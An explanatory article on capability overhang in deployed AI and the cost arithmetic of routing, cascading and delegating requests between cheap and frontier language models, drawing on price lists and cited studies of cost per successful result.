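# Capability overhang in deployed AI and the routing of work between cheap and expensive models

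## What capability overhang and tiered routing mean

Capability overhang is the surplus of an AI model's ability over what a given task needs. A language model that can work through a fault in a large codebase for days can also sort a customer's email into "billing" or "delivery", but sorting the email uses almost none of its ability. This surplus matters because companies sell access to several models at very different prices, and the most capable, called frontier models, usually cost the most. Organisations have therefore begun to give routine steps to smaller, cheaper, less capable models and keep frontier models for steps that need judgement. Tiered routing means choosing a model for each request instead of once for the whole organisation.

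### Tokens, prices and tiers

Providers bill by the token, a piece of text. *Pricing*, Anthropic's price guide for its Claude models, estimates that a token is roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word. Customers pay one rate for input tokens (the question and any accompanying instructions, documents and earlier conversation) and a higher rate for the output tokens the model writes. Across Anthropic's current range, the output rate is five times the input rate. Text that the provider has cached from an earlier request costs a fraction of the normal input price, and work that can wait for batch processing is half price.

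Anthropic gives the example of a one-hour coding session with Claude Opus 5, an earlier model priced at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The session uses 50,000 input tokens, which cost $0.25, and 15,000 output tokens, which cost $0.375. An hour of running time on Anthropic's servers adds $0.08, for a total of $0.705. Output makes up less than a quarter of the tokens but more than half of the cost. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the total falls to $0.525.

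A tier is a level in a set of models ranked by price and capability. Anthropic has four, and the table gives the rates its *Claude Platform* listed in late November 2026. The last column shows the cost of processing 100,000 customer-support messages, assuming each takes 800 input tokens and 200 output tokens.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | What Anthropic recommends it for | 100,000 support messages |
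|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | Demanding reasoning and long autonomous work | $1,440 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | Long-running coding and knowledge work | $720 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | Well-scoped everyday tasks | $360 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | High-volume sorting, extraction and routing | $18 |

Fable costs twice as much as Opus, and Opus twice as much as Sonnet, but Sonnet costs twenty times as much as Haiku. Most of the potential savings therefore come from finding work that Haiku can do. Fable costs eighty times as much as Haiku only for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Above that length, Haiku's rates rise fivefold, so Fable costs sixteen times as much. The last column also assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens for the same job, which is roughly accurate for a short reply but often wrong for a long task.

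Anthropic does not tell its customers to buy the best model it sells. It released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page, it recommends starting with Opus 5.5 "for most everyday coding and knowledge work". The developer guide, Anthropic's *Models overview*, adds a rule for moving up: use Fable for demanding reasoning and long autonomous jobs, or when a customer's own tests show that Opus falls short even at a higher effort setting. (Effort is a control for how much work a model puts into an answer, and so for how many tokens it uses.)

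Anthropic's published scores support this advice more on some tests than on others. On the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, Fable completed 41.3% and Opus 21.3%. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Opus scored slightly higher in head-to-head comparisons, 1,800 points to 1,785, though Fable met more of the written requirements. Fable's surplus capability therefore depends heavily on the job. The advice is somewhat credible because Anthropic is steering customers towards a product at half the price, but it covers only the top two tiers, and Opus 5.5 is a very strong model. It doesn't show that Haiku could do the same work. For tasks that Haiku can handle, Anthropic's *Choosing the right Claude model* similarly advises that using Opus spends tokens "for no gain".

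### Three uses of one phrase

Other people have used "capability overhang" for quite different things, and the differences matter because each use implies its own remedy.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, applied the term to GPT-4 in March 2023, just after OpenAI released it. In a passage reproduced on Simon Willison's Weblog, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners had "a clue as to the true extent of GPT-4's capability surface", and that nobody therefore knew the full range of possible misuse. In this sense, the overhang is the set of abilities in a released model that nobody has found yet, whatever the model's price. People can find them through better prompts, better tools around the model and more thorough testing. The danger is that a safety test will miss an ability and make the model look safer than it is.

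OpenAI gave the phrase a commercial meaning in January 2026. Its report *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), aimed largely at governments, defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how most people use them. *AI for self empowerment* (2026), an OpenAI statement from the same month, defines it slightly differently, as the gap between what the systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them.

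The report's headline figure is that the typical power user, at the 95th percentile, uses seven times as much of ChatGPT's "thinking capabilities" as the typical user, at the median. OpenAI measured this by counting reasoning tokens, the text that a model generates while working towards an answer, among subscribers to the $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus plan. Per message the difference is almost threefold, so much of the sevenfold gap presumably comes from power users sending more messages. OpenAI's employees averaged fifteen times as much as the typical Plus user. Among people who use a paid ChatGPT Enterprise account at least monthly, 19% had never used data analysis and 14% had never used reasoning.

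OpenAI concedes that reasoning tokens are an imperfect proxy and that Plus subscribers in poorer countries may be unusually keen users. More fundamentally, token counts measure computing used, not usefulness. OpenAI says the model spends more effort on harder questions, so a subscriber with a low count may have easier ones. Almost any service has heavy users who use several times the median. The sevenfold figure shows that use varies widely among people who pay the same price, but it doesn't distinguish those who are missing out from those who already have what they need.

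OpenAI's remedy is to get people to move from asking questions to handing over whole tasks, and it offers governments training schemes, certifications and partnerships to encourage this. It also sells the product it wants people to use more. In his February 2026 essay *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans called the talk of a gap "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit", meaning that too few people badly want the product as it stands. Evans pointed out that only 5% of ChatGPT's users pay, and that 80% sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. A better model may not help someone who cannot think of anything to ask this week. The trouble could be the blank text box, or a chatbot could be the wrong product for what that person does.

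This is a good objection to OpenAI's remedy, and the sevenfold figure is not evidence against it. The objection has limited reach, though, because Evans's numbers describe all ChatGPT users, most of whom pay nothing. Companies that run their own workloads and pay by the token have the opposite complaint. Siegler (2026), in *The AI Overkill Era*, cited reports that AI bills were running out of control at many firms, and suggested that the industry was moving towards a world where "frontier AI isn't needed for most workflows". Siegler added that this had technically always been true, but that people were now acting on it, for instance by designing personal computers and phones to run small models themselves.

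Here the overhang is the capability a model has beyond what the task needs, and the remedy is a cheaper model. Clayton Christensen used an older business term for the same pattern, writing that products "overshoot" their customers when they improve beyond what buyers can use. The Christensen Institute's *Are frontier AI models overshooting the Job to Be Done?* asks whether frontier models have reached that point.

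In *Small Models Have Arrived*, software founder French-Owen (2026) described a favourite private test in which a model researches someone online and builds a news page to suit them. A run cost about $1 with the previous generation of mid-priced models and about $0.10 with GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model whose results French-Owen judged "pretty decent". For coding, however, French-Owen still almost always picked the most expensive models available.

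A firm can have both OpenAI's gap and the surplus. An insurer might have claims staff who have never opened the data-analysis tool, and also a program that sends every incoming email to Fable to find out which department it belongs to. This insurer needs to train its staff and switch the program to a cheaper model. A manager who confuses the two problems might respond to a report of shallow use among staff by buying more powerful models for everything.

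### Routing, cascades and delegation

There are three main ways to divide work between tiers, and a support inbox at an online shop can illustrate all of them.

Routing means choosing which model handles a request before any model has answered it. The system that chooses is called a router, and it may itself be a small model. It reads and labels each message, then sends "Where is my parcel?" to Haiku and a complaint that threatens legal action to Opus. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists request routing among the model's uses, and Anthropic's platform page offers a ready-made prompt for sorting support tickets into categories. A router's weakness is that it sees only the question. "Can I still return it?" is five words long, but the right answer may depend on a purchase date, a repair history and consumer law. Sending that message to a model too weak for it is called under-routing, while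 sending the parcel question to Fable, a stronger model than it needs, is called over-routing.

Routing can serve safety as well as save money. In most Claude applications, when Anthropic's safeguards flag a question to Fable 5.2, it goes automatically to Opus 4.8 if it is about cybersecurity and to Opus 5 if it is about biology. Those users get a weaker model because of the question's topic, regardless of its difficulty.

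In a cascade, the cheap model tries first. Haiku drafts a reply to every message in the inbox, and an acceptance check tests whether each draft is good enough to use. The check might be a few lines of ordinary software that compare the order number and refund amount in the draft with the shop's records. If the draft fails, the message goes to Opus. This is called escalation, a term that covers any handover to a stronger model, or to a person, after a weaker model has tried. A cascade can use the cheap model's answer to decide whether to escalate, whereas a router has to choose a model before there is an answer. But the shop pays for both models on every message that escalates, and the customer waits longer. The check also catches only the kinds of error that somebody thought to test for, so this one would pass a draft with the correct refund amount and the wrong returns policy.

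Delegation splits a job into steps and gives them to different tiers. Suppose a wholesale customer disputes a year of invoices. Fable plans the work and hands each month to a separate copy of Haiku, which extracts the totals. Fable then compares the twelve results and writes the reply. Anthropic describes this arrangement, with Fable or Opus as the planner. It also promotes the reverse, called "advisor strategy", in which a cheaper model does the job and consults a stronger one about its plan or finished work. In both cases, the stronger model reads and writes less than it would alone, and the result depends on how well the models pass information between them.

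### Three claims and the case for the strongest model

The argument for all these arrangements rests on three claims, and people often offer evidence for one as if it settled the others.

One claim is that a surplus exists, meaning that a smaller model does some tasks as well as a frontier model. If Haiku answers 90 of every 100 support messages as well as Fable does, a shop has a surplus, but it still has to identify the ten that Haiku answers less well.

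Tiered routing depends on a system being able to tell in advance which tasks don't need the stronger model. Otherwise, the shop must either send everything to Haiku and accept ten worse answers in every hundred, or send everything to Fable and pay for capability that most tasks don't need.

Even with a good router, the errors and checks that routing adds may cost more than it saves. At the prices in the table, moving one message from Fable to Haiku saves about 1.4 cents, so one mistaken $50 refund cancels the saving on about 3,500 messages.

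Calculations like that one are part of why some people prefer to use the strongest model by default. Anthropic's *Claude models explained*, a guide from before the release of Fable 5.2, advises customers to start with the most intelligent generally available model and control the cost through the effort setting. The guide argues that a more capable model often needs fewer attempts and less reasoning to get a task right, so the cost per task can be lower even though the price per token is higher. It also says that when a small model fails, it is harder to tell whether the model was too weak or the customer had set the system up badly.

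A model with a higher token price can cost less per task. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reported results on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a model's code change is good enough to merge into a real project. Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 a task at its "High" effort setting. Opus 5.5, at half the token price, needed its "Max" setting to reach a nearly identical score and cost $12.82. This compares Opus at its most expensive setting with Fable well below its top one, and a customer who accepts a slightly lower score might still do better with Opus. Spending more doesn't reliably raise the score, either. At "Max", Fable's average cost rose to $44.70 and its score fell below its score at the next-lower setting.

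The harm from undetected errors is harder to quantify. In a testimonial on Anthropic's platform page, a customer describes asking three models for a database query that combined countries' debt records. All three queries ran, but only Fable's returned the expected figures. The other two added up the country totals wrongly and produced amounts five to eight times too large. Anthropic chose the testimonial and it concerns a single test, but it shows the kind of error that would go undetected if the only check were whether the query ran.

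More capable models do not always perform better, however. The World Economic Forum's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (2026) describes controlled tests in which an enterprise system for handling supplier invoices did worst in its most capable and most expensive configuration. One invoice system is limited evidence for a general rule, but it shows that even the top tier needs testing.

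Anthropic's guide also allows for exceptions. Customers who care most about speed or cost can try lower tiers, and some may prefer to start at the bottom and move up until the quality is good enough. Much of the disagreement is about whether to start at the top or the bottom, and the kind of work probably matters more than either side's general rule. A long coding task gives a weak model many chances to go wrong and start again, and a stronger model makes up for its higher price by avoiding those retries. A reply to "Where is my parcel?" takes one attempt with either model, so a stronger model saves no retries to offset the eightyfold difference in token price.

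## The arithmetic of when routing saves money

Routing saves a company money only on the requests that stay with the cheap model, and there is a net saving only if the extra mistakes cost less than the company saves on those requests. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) derives most of the short formulas for these two conditions. It also tests a real cascade, which saved far less than the price lists alone would suggest.

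### What two tiers can save

Take a cheap model that costs 1 unit per request and a strong one that costs r units, so that r is the price ratio. A company that sends everything to the strong model pays r per request. If it sends up only a share f and leaves the rest with the cheap model, it pays f × r + (1 − f) on average. Its bill therefore falls by a factor of

r / (f × r + 1 − f)

At r = 25 and f = 10%, the average request costs 2.5 + 0.9 = 3.4 units instead of 25, which cuts the bill by a factor of 7.4. At f = 5%, the bill falls by a factor of 11.4.

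The price ratio can change suddenly. On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of Luna, the cheapest of its GPT-5.6 models, by about 80% and left the price of Sol, the most powerful, unchanged, as Axios reported in *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). This raised the ratio between the two from 5 to 25. From 21 August, a promotional price for Sol lowered the ratio to 20 for input and about 17 for output, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. In the newer GPT-6 family, OpenAI charges 100 times as much for Astra, the top model, as for GPT-6 Luna. The table shows how many times smaller the bill becomes at three of these ratios.

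| Price ratio | OpenAI models with this ratio | 2% sent up | 5% sent up | 10% sent up | 30% sent up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna before 30 July | 4.6 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 25 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna just after 30 July | 16.9 | 11.4 | 7.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | GPT-6 Astra and Luna | 33.6 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 3.3 |

The saving can't exceed r, which a company would reach only by sending no work to the expensive model. It also can't exceed 1/f, because the company pays full price on the share f however cheap the small model gets. At f = 30%, raising the price ratio from 25 to 100 increases the saving only slightly. A company in that position would gain much more by finding more work its current small model can do than by looking for a cheaper one.

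The formula also provides a check on advertised savings. A tenfold saving is impossible if the expensive model costs less than 10 times as much as the cheap one. If it costs 25 times as much, a tenfold saving requires sending no more than 6.25% of requests to the expensive model.

All this treats requests as equal in length, and hard requests are often long. Suppose the company sends up 2% of its requests at r = 25, which should cut the bill 16.9-fold, but those requests use 100 times as many tokens as the rest. They then account for two thirds of all the tokens. If t is the number of times longer the sent-up requests are, the corrected saving is

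(1 − f + f × t) / ((1 − f) / r + f × t)

which comes to about 1.5. Even a free small model would hardly improve on that, because most of the spending was never on the easy requests. In practice, a support inbox with a few very long disputes may have much less to gain than its message count suggests.

Token prices are also misleading when two models use different numbers of tokens on the same job, as Opus and Fable did on FrontierCode. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) compared AI agents built on several models. GPT-5-nano, the weakest model and the cheapest per token, needed an average of 78 model calls and 144 minutes per task, while DeepSeek-V3.2 needed 56 calls and 47 minutes. The price ratio in the formula therefore has to compare the full cost of handling a request, including retries. Using full cost can also widen the gap between models, since a strong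 model with eight times the token price that writes answers eight times as long costs 64 times as much.

### Telling easy requests from hard ones

The formula takes f as given. In practice f depends on how good the answers have to be and on how well the router can tell requests apart.

Elbakoury and colleagues give an example in which a cheap model answers 90% of requests correctly, a strong one answers 99%, and the company wants 98%. If nothing about a request shows whether the cheap model will get it right, the router can do no better than split the traffic at random. The fraction f sent to the strong model must then satisfy 0.90 × (1 − f) + 0.99 × f = 0.98, so f = 88.9%. If the strong model costs 25 times as much as the cheap one, the bill is lower by a factor of 1.12, or about 11%, than if every request went to the strong model.

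Now suppose the models and prices stay the same, but the router can spot exactly the requests that the cheap model would get wrong, and the strong model would get nine in ten of those right. The system then reaches 98% accuracy by sending 8.9% of the traffic to the strong model, and the bill falls by a factor of eight.

The router in the first case could still be perfectly calibrated, because if it gives every request a 90% chance of success with the cheap model, 90% do succeed. But it lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher scores to requests that will succeed than to those that will fail. When a vendor reports that its small model handles 90% of cases, it is therefore useful to ask whether the vendor can predict which ones.

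Elbakoury and colleagues show that a router can waste money even if it can estimate each model's chance of success on each request. This can happen when it uses the expensive model only if the cheap model's chance falls below a fixed bar, say 80%. Suppose two types of request are equally common, and the expensive model raises the success rate from 79% to 80% on one and from 81% to 100% on the other. The router upgrades the first type, gaining one point, and leaves the second on the cheap model, though upgrading it would gain nineteen.

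The better rule is to buy upgrades where they add the most quality per extra dollar. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, prove a general version. For a fixed budget, the best router gives each request to whichever model has the highest value of

quality − λ × cost

where λ is an exchange rate between money and quality, the same for every request and set so that the router just uses up the budget. If two models tie, the router splits the tied requests at random in whatever proportion meets the budget. With two models, this amounts to upgrading whenever the quality gained per extra dollar clears a cutoff.

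Under this rule, difficulty alone doesn't justify using the strong model. A request that neither model can handle should stay with the cheap one or go to a person. The cutoff also depends on prices. A company that tuned its router in early July, when Sol cost five times as much as Luna, would have had to retune it in August even though neither model had changed. The proof takes the quality estimates as given, and Dekoninck and colleagues stress that even the best rule fails when those estimates are poor.

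### When a cascade pays

A cascade pays for a cheap answer to every request. Let a be the share of cheap answers that the acceptance check lets through. The average cost per request is the price of the cheap model plus (1 − a) times the price of the strong one. That total is lower than the cost of going straight to the strong model only if

a > cost of the cheap model / cost of the strong model

When the expensive model costs 25 times as much as the cheap one, a cascade saves money only if the check accepts more than 4% of the cheap model's answers, which is easy. In a cascade from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, the token price only doubles, so the check must accept more than half.

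This test works only when the strong model is the last stage. Elbakoury and colleagues construct a cascade of three models costing 1, 2 and 100 units, in which the cheapest settles only a tenth of the requests. It would have to settle half to pass the test against the middle model. Yet removing it raises the average cost from 12.8 units to 22, because the middle model's check would reject the requests the cheapest had been settling and send them to the 100-unit model. A company with several tiers has to add up the full cost of each path.

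The acceptance check also costs money, sometimes more than the answer it judges. For example, a small model's confidence can be measured by asking it the same question several times and seeing whether its answers agree. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) calculates that if the small model answers ten times and 10% of requests still escalate, the cascade saves money only when the strong model costs more than 11.1 times as much per answer. At 30% escalation, the break-even ratio rises to 14.3. Below the break-even ratio, calling the strong model every time is cheaper, however good the signal.

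The errors that get through are the other cost. Overall accuracy in a two-model cascade is

a × (accuracy of accepted answers) + (1 − a) × (strong model's accuracy on the rejected requests)

Published scores don't show how accurate the cheap model's accepted answers will be, or how accurate the expensive model will be on the questions passed to it. A good check makes accepted answers more accurate than the cheap model's average. Two models that are each right half the time can reach 75% together if the check catches every wrong first answer and the second model gets half of those questions right. A bad check accepts nearly everything, which keeps costs low but lets wrong answers through. In one of Elbakoury and colleagues' tests, on small Qwen models, a paid checker accepted answers it scored at 90 or more out of 100, and 81% of them were wrong. A plain program that compared each answer with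 the source document accepted only 27% of answers, none of them wrong.

The strong model is usually less accurate on the rejected requests than on average, because they are harder for it too. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, compares escalating by confidence score with escalating the same number of requests at random. The benefit of using the score depends on how much better it separates the cheap model's right answers from its wrong ones than it separates the strong model's. A score that mainly tracks difficulty leads to escalating questions that both models get wrong.

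Bouchard tested cascades on five sets of questions with a pool of eight models and nine kinds of score. Two-model cascades beat the best single model available for the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model did not improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points. Most of the models were older, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-8B, so the exact gains may not carry over to newer ones, but a company building its first cascade has little reason to start with more than two models.

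Once the cheap model has answered, the company has already paid for it, so it should compare the expected gain from escalating with the strong model's full price. A router chooses before either model runs, so it compares the gain with the difference between the two prices. Elbakoury and colleagues found that cascades using the router's rule escalate too often, sometimes at a loss.

Dekoninck and colleagues combine the two methods in cascade routing, where the system can start with any model, check its answer, and then stop or try any other model. In their tests, the results depended on when the system got useful information. On SWE-Bench, a set of real software bugs, they assumed that the correct tests were available to check each proposed fix. Routing before the attempt scored 40.5 on a measure that averages quality over a range of budgets, the same as mixing models at random, while cascade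 routing scored 54.2. On a mixture of maths and coding questions, with specialist models for each, the system can tell from the question which model to use. Plain routing and cascade routing both scored 58.2 there, and an ordinary cascade scored 47.0. When the system had only a noisy estimate of quality, cascade routing's advantage shrank to at most 1.2 points. The SWE-Bench figure is best read as an upper limit, because a company fixing a new bug seldom has a complete set of correct tests beforehand.

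### What a wrong answer costs

So far the formulas have treated quality as a target. Putting a price on failure turns the question into a single sum. Let c be a model's cost per task, p its success rate and L the average loss when it fails. The full cost per task is

c + (1 − p) × L

A cheap model might cost $0.01 a task and succeed 97% of the time, while a strong one costs $0.25 and succeeds 99% of the time. The strong model costs $0.24 more per task and fails 2 percentage points less often. If L is the average cost of a failure, the two break even when 0.02 × L = 0.24, or L = $12. The cheap model is less expensive overall when a failure costs less than $12 on average, and the strong one is when it costs more.

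In general, the break-even loss from a failure is the difference in cost between two models divided by the difference in their success rates. Always using the strongest model is right whenever the typical loss exceeds that figure. For example, Haiku saves 1.4 cents over Fable on a support message. If Haiku fails ten percentage points more often, it is worth using only where a failure costs less than 14 cents, and almost any wrong answer to a customer costs more than that. If the gap is a tenth of a point, the threshold rises to about $14. If there is no gap, no loss is large enough to justify Fable. The choice therefore depends heavily on a difference in success rates that is often too small for an ordinary trial to detect.

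L is an average over all failures, including the ones that somebody catches. A cheap check that catches most errors before they reach a customer lowers L and widens the range in which the small model is the cheaper choice. The same arithmetic explains why companies tune routers cautiously. In the $12 example, sending the large model a request that the small one could have handled wastes 24 cents, while giving the small model a request that it then fails costs L. Small gaps in success rate matter more in jobs with many steps, because errors accumulate.

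Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, call this loss the price of error, the amount a user would pay to avoid one mistake. They suggest perhaps $1 for a shop's search engine and more than $100 for hospital note-taking. For medical diagnosis, they multiply the average malpractice payout, about $500,000, by the chance that a diagnostic error leads to a lawsuit, to get $333. This figure counts only errors that end in a claim, so the cost to patients is presumably much higher.

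They then compared a single large model, Qwen3 235B, with three cascades ending in that model, on the hardest questions in a mathematics test. The large model alone was generally the better choice once an error cost more than $0.10. They concluded that anyone automating meaningful human work should typically use the most powerful model available, because mistakes will usually cost far more than tokens.

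The conclusion holds up well for difficult work, but Zellinger and Thomson tested cascades only on hard requests, and cascades save money on easy ones. The threshold also depended on how they valued time. It rose from $0.10 to $10 per error when they valued a minute of waiting at $0.50, and to $1,000 at $10 a minute. One of the three cascades was an exception. It began with Llama 3.1 405B, which was mediocre on these questions but unusually good at judging its own answers, and it beat the large model alone in most scenarios, even with errors priced at up to $10,000. Llama 3.1 405B also did the marking, with access to the correct answers, but Zellinger and Thomson think this biased the results only slightly in its favour.

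### Cost per successful result

A simpler measure is the expected cost of one correct answer, which *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines as the cost of an attempt divided by its success rate. A model that costs $0.10 and succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, so each success costs $0.20. For each problem, the paper took the cheapest option, including a human expert where that cost less. Two-digit addition cost about $0.00005 a problem with the small Llama-3.1-8B and $0.019 with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. But problems from a hard mathematics competition cost $15.33 each with the small model and $2.85 with o1.

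Cost per success is useful for comparing models on work where failures are obvious and harmless. It is narrower than the break-even loss because it assumes that somebody notices every failure and that the only harm is the price of another attempt. In the $12 example, each success costs $0.0103 with the cheap model and $0.2525 with the strong one, so the cheap model looks about 24 times better no matter how much a failure costs.

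It also assumes that each retry is as likely to succeed as the attempt before it. Zellinger and Thomson object that this holds only if each attempt is at a new, randomly chosen question, and Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, works out the consequence. Suppose a model solves half of its tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. One attempt at each task solves 50% of them, at 2 units per success if an attempt costs 1 unit. Nine in ten of the failures are hard tasks, so retrying the failures once raises the total only to 59% and the cost per success to about 2.5 units. If the model had a 50% chance on every task, two attempts would solve 75% and the cost per success would stay at 2 units.

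Huang then replayed recorded runs of OpenHands, a coding agent, using GPT-5 on 500 software tasks. One attempt per task solved 59.7% at $0.70 per success. Allowing up to four attempts solved 70.0% but raised the cost per success to $1.32. Each additional task solved cost about $3 on the second attempt, about $7 on the third, and about $10 on the fourth. Every attempt in the replay started without information from earlier failures, and a system that learns from its errors might do better. Still, the rising cost is a reason to escalate early. Once the next success from the same model costs $7 or $10, a stronger model can cost ten times as much per attempt and still be cheaper per success, provided it solves enough of the remaining tasks.

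The ranking of models by cost per success can change with the definition of success. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran eighteen models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol was the cheapest per successful attempt, at $0.127. When only tasks that a model completed on all 20 attempts were counted, GPT-5.4 was the cheapest, at $6.80 per task. GPT-6 Astra rose from eighth place to second, and Sol dropped to third. A business that runs the same process every day may care more about the second ranking. Neither ranking includes the cost of fixing failures.

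Counting the cost of failed runs can also change which router saves more. In *TwinRouterBench* (2026), ClawRouter, which follows fixed rules, appears to save 67.7% of costs, against 61.8% for SR-KNN. After the benchmark charges each router for the runs it failed, ClawRouter saves 53.8% and SR-KNN 56.2%.

### A measured cascade and an assumed workload

Elbakoury and colleagues tested their accounting on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. GPT-6 Luna answered each question, and a second call to Luna rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 100. If the rating was too low, the question went to GPT-6.1 Sol. Both models ran at low reasoning effort. The researchers used 200 questions for development and 1,319 others for the final test. They priced every call, including the confidence checks and the discarded answers.

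At its strictest setting, the cascade answered 97.95% of the questions correctly, against 97.88% for Sol alone. The difference is about one question, well within chance. Sol alone cost 2.19 times as much as the cascade. OpenAI lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 20 times the token price of GPT-6 Luna in its ChatGPT Work and Codex products, so the measured saving factor was about a ninth of the maximum those prices imply.

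The cost of checking caused part of the shortfall. Without it, the same decisions would have appeared to cut costs by a factor of 2.70, so the confidence ratings alone cost about 9% of what Sol would have charged for the whole job. The rejected questions were also harder than average. Sol answered 94.1% of them correctly, compared with 97.9% overall. Predicting the cascade's accuracy from Sol's overall score would have given 98.9%, but the actual accuracy was 97.95%.

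This is good evidence that a cascade can save money without losing accuracy when the questions are easy, since Sol alone missed only about 2%. It's weak evidence about harder or messier work. The test covered one set of questions and one pair of models, with one answer per model to each question. The questions have also been public since 2021, so they may have been in the models' training data. The cascade worked because its check could use an answer. In a follow-up on 2,500 fresh questions, a trained router that chose a model from the question alone scored 96.28%, no better than the 96.32% scored by a random mixture of the two models at the same cost.

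The same paper contains a worked example with much larger savings. A hypothetical company makes 2 million requests a month, at prices that match those OpenAI charged for its three GPT-5.6 models between 30 July and 21 August. Sending everything to the top tier costs $30,000. If 90% of requests end at the small model, 8% at the middle one and 2% at the top, a router cuts the bill to $2,772, a 10.8-fold saving. With a cascade, the company pays for every stage a request passes through, so the same final split costs $3,066, a 9.8-fold saving.

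The router's saving drops to 7.9-fold if the 2% of requests that go to the top tier are three times as long as the rest. The cascade's saving falls to 1.9-fold if it uses the middle model as its checker instead of a simple automatic test.

The split is an assumption. As Elbakoury and colleagues acknowledge, nobody ran a router or a cascade on this traffic to test whether the small model could handle 90% of it to an acceptable standard. The formula correctly converts a given split into dollars, but it can't show whether any router could achieve that split, how many of the small model's answers would be wrong, or what those errors would cost. Even a split that keeps average quality high may leave one group of users with much worse answers.

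A company can replace the assumption with a measurement by running a sample of its own requests through each model and grading the answers. One run per model isn't enough. Elbakoury and colleagues describe a type of request on which a small model succeeds 60% of the time and a middle one 90%, when the company needs 85%. If the company tries each model once and labels the request with the cheapest one that succeeded, the small model gets the label 60% of the time. A router trained on those labels will learn to send these requests to the small model, which fails on 40% of them.

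## Tests of how much everyday work smaller models can do

The direct way to find out whether a surplus exists is to give small and large models the same ordinary tasks and mark the answers. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a study from Stanford University and the AI cloud company Together AI, did this with about a million questions and more than 20 models that can run on a desktop computer. The small models between them could answer 88.7% of the questions, while the best single small model answered about 71%. That difference matters when deciding which work to give a cheap model.

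### A million single questions

Half of the questions were prompts that people had typed into ChatGPT, from a public collection called WildChat. Another half-million came from NaturalReasoning, a set of questions with known answers in subjects such as mathematics, physics and chemistry. Two exam-style sets, MMLU Pro and SuperGPQA, added 12,000 and 26,500 multiple-choice questions. All of the questions were single-turn, meaning the model reads one message and gives one answer.

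Questions with known answers were simple to mark. Chat prompts rarely have a known answer, so a judge model compared each small model's reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model, on a five-point scale. The small model succeeded if the judge rated its reply better or called a tie. Counting ties is reasonable because a company that switches to a cheaper model wants equally good answers for less money. But if the judge misses a mistake in the small model's reply, it may call a tie, which counts as a success. The paper's appendices name GPT-4o as the judge in one place and Qwen3-235B in another. If Qwen3-235B was the judge, it was comparing the small models' replies with its own.

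A model counted as small if it had up to 20 billion active parameters, the ones it uses for any one token. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. Most models use all of them for every token, but a mixture-of-experts model uses only some. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI, was the best single performer. It has 120 billion parameters but fewer than 20 billion are active, so it runs at roughly the speed and power of a much smaller model, though it still needs memory for all 120 billion. A compressed version fits on an Apple desktop with 128 GB of memory. By total size, it would be a medium model under the classes in *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, a page from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Qwen3-4B, small enough for a phone, answered 49.6% of the questions.

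### Why 88.7% and 71% differ

The 88.7% figure is the share of questions that at least one of the 20 or more models got right. A company would reach it only with a router that always picked a model that got the question right. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the gap to different models being good at different things.

Some of the panel's score must also be luck. MMLU Pro offers ten possible answers to each question. Under this rule, twenty models guessing independently at random would score 88%, because at least one would be right that often. Real models don't answer at random and tend to make the same mistakes, so the true effect is smaller, but it will be largest on the hardest questions. On SuperGPQA, the set with the lowest scores, the best single small model got 51.5% and the panel at least 77%. The panel beat the best of three frontier models on three of the four sets, which the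 paper attributes to having more models to choose from.

The headline figure also seems to weight the four sets equally. A plain average of their scores is 88.9%, and equal weighting would make 12,000 exam questions count as much as half a million chats. The paper also gives two figures for how many NaturalReasoning questions at least one small model could answer, 88.3% in the main results and 63.0% in an appendix. The lower figure is below the 65% that GPT-OSS-120B scored on its own, so the two counts must have used different models or marking. For a company choosing one cheap model, 71% is the better starting point.

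Success rates varied widely around that average. The best small model won or tied on 88.9% of the chat prompts but answered only 64.9% of the NaturalReasoning questions. The panel's success rate exceeded 93% in creative fields and fell to 60% in architecture and engineering. But the kind of question seems to matter more than the occupation. GPT-OSS-120B succeeded on 90.0% of the chats about architecture and engineering and 51.6% of the SuperGPQA questions in that category. For office and administrative support, the figures were 88.5% and 44.8%.

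Few of the chats were office work. Arts, design, sports, entertainment and media accounted for 47.1%, compared with 3.9% for business and finance and 1.4% for office and administrative support. The chat result is therefore good evidence of what people typed into a free-form chatbot, but much weaker evidence of what a company's staff or software would send.

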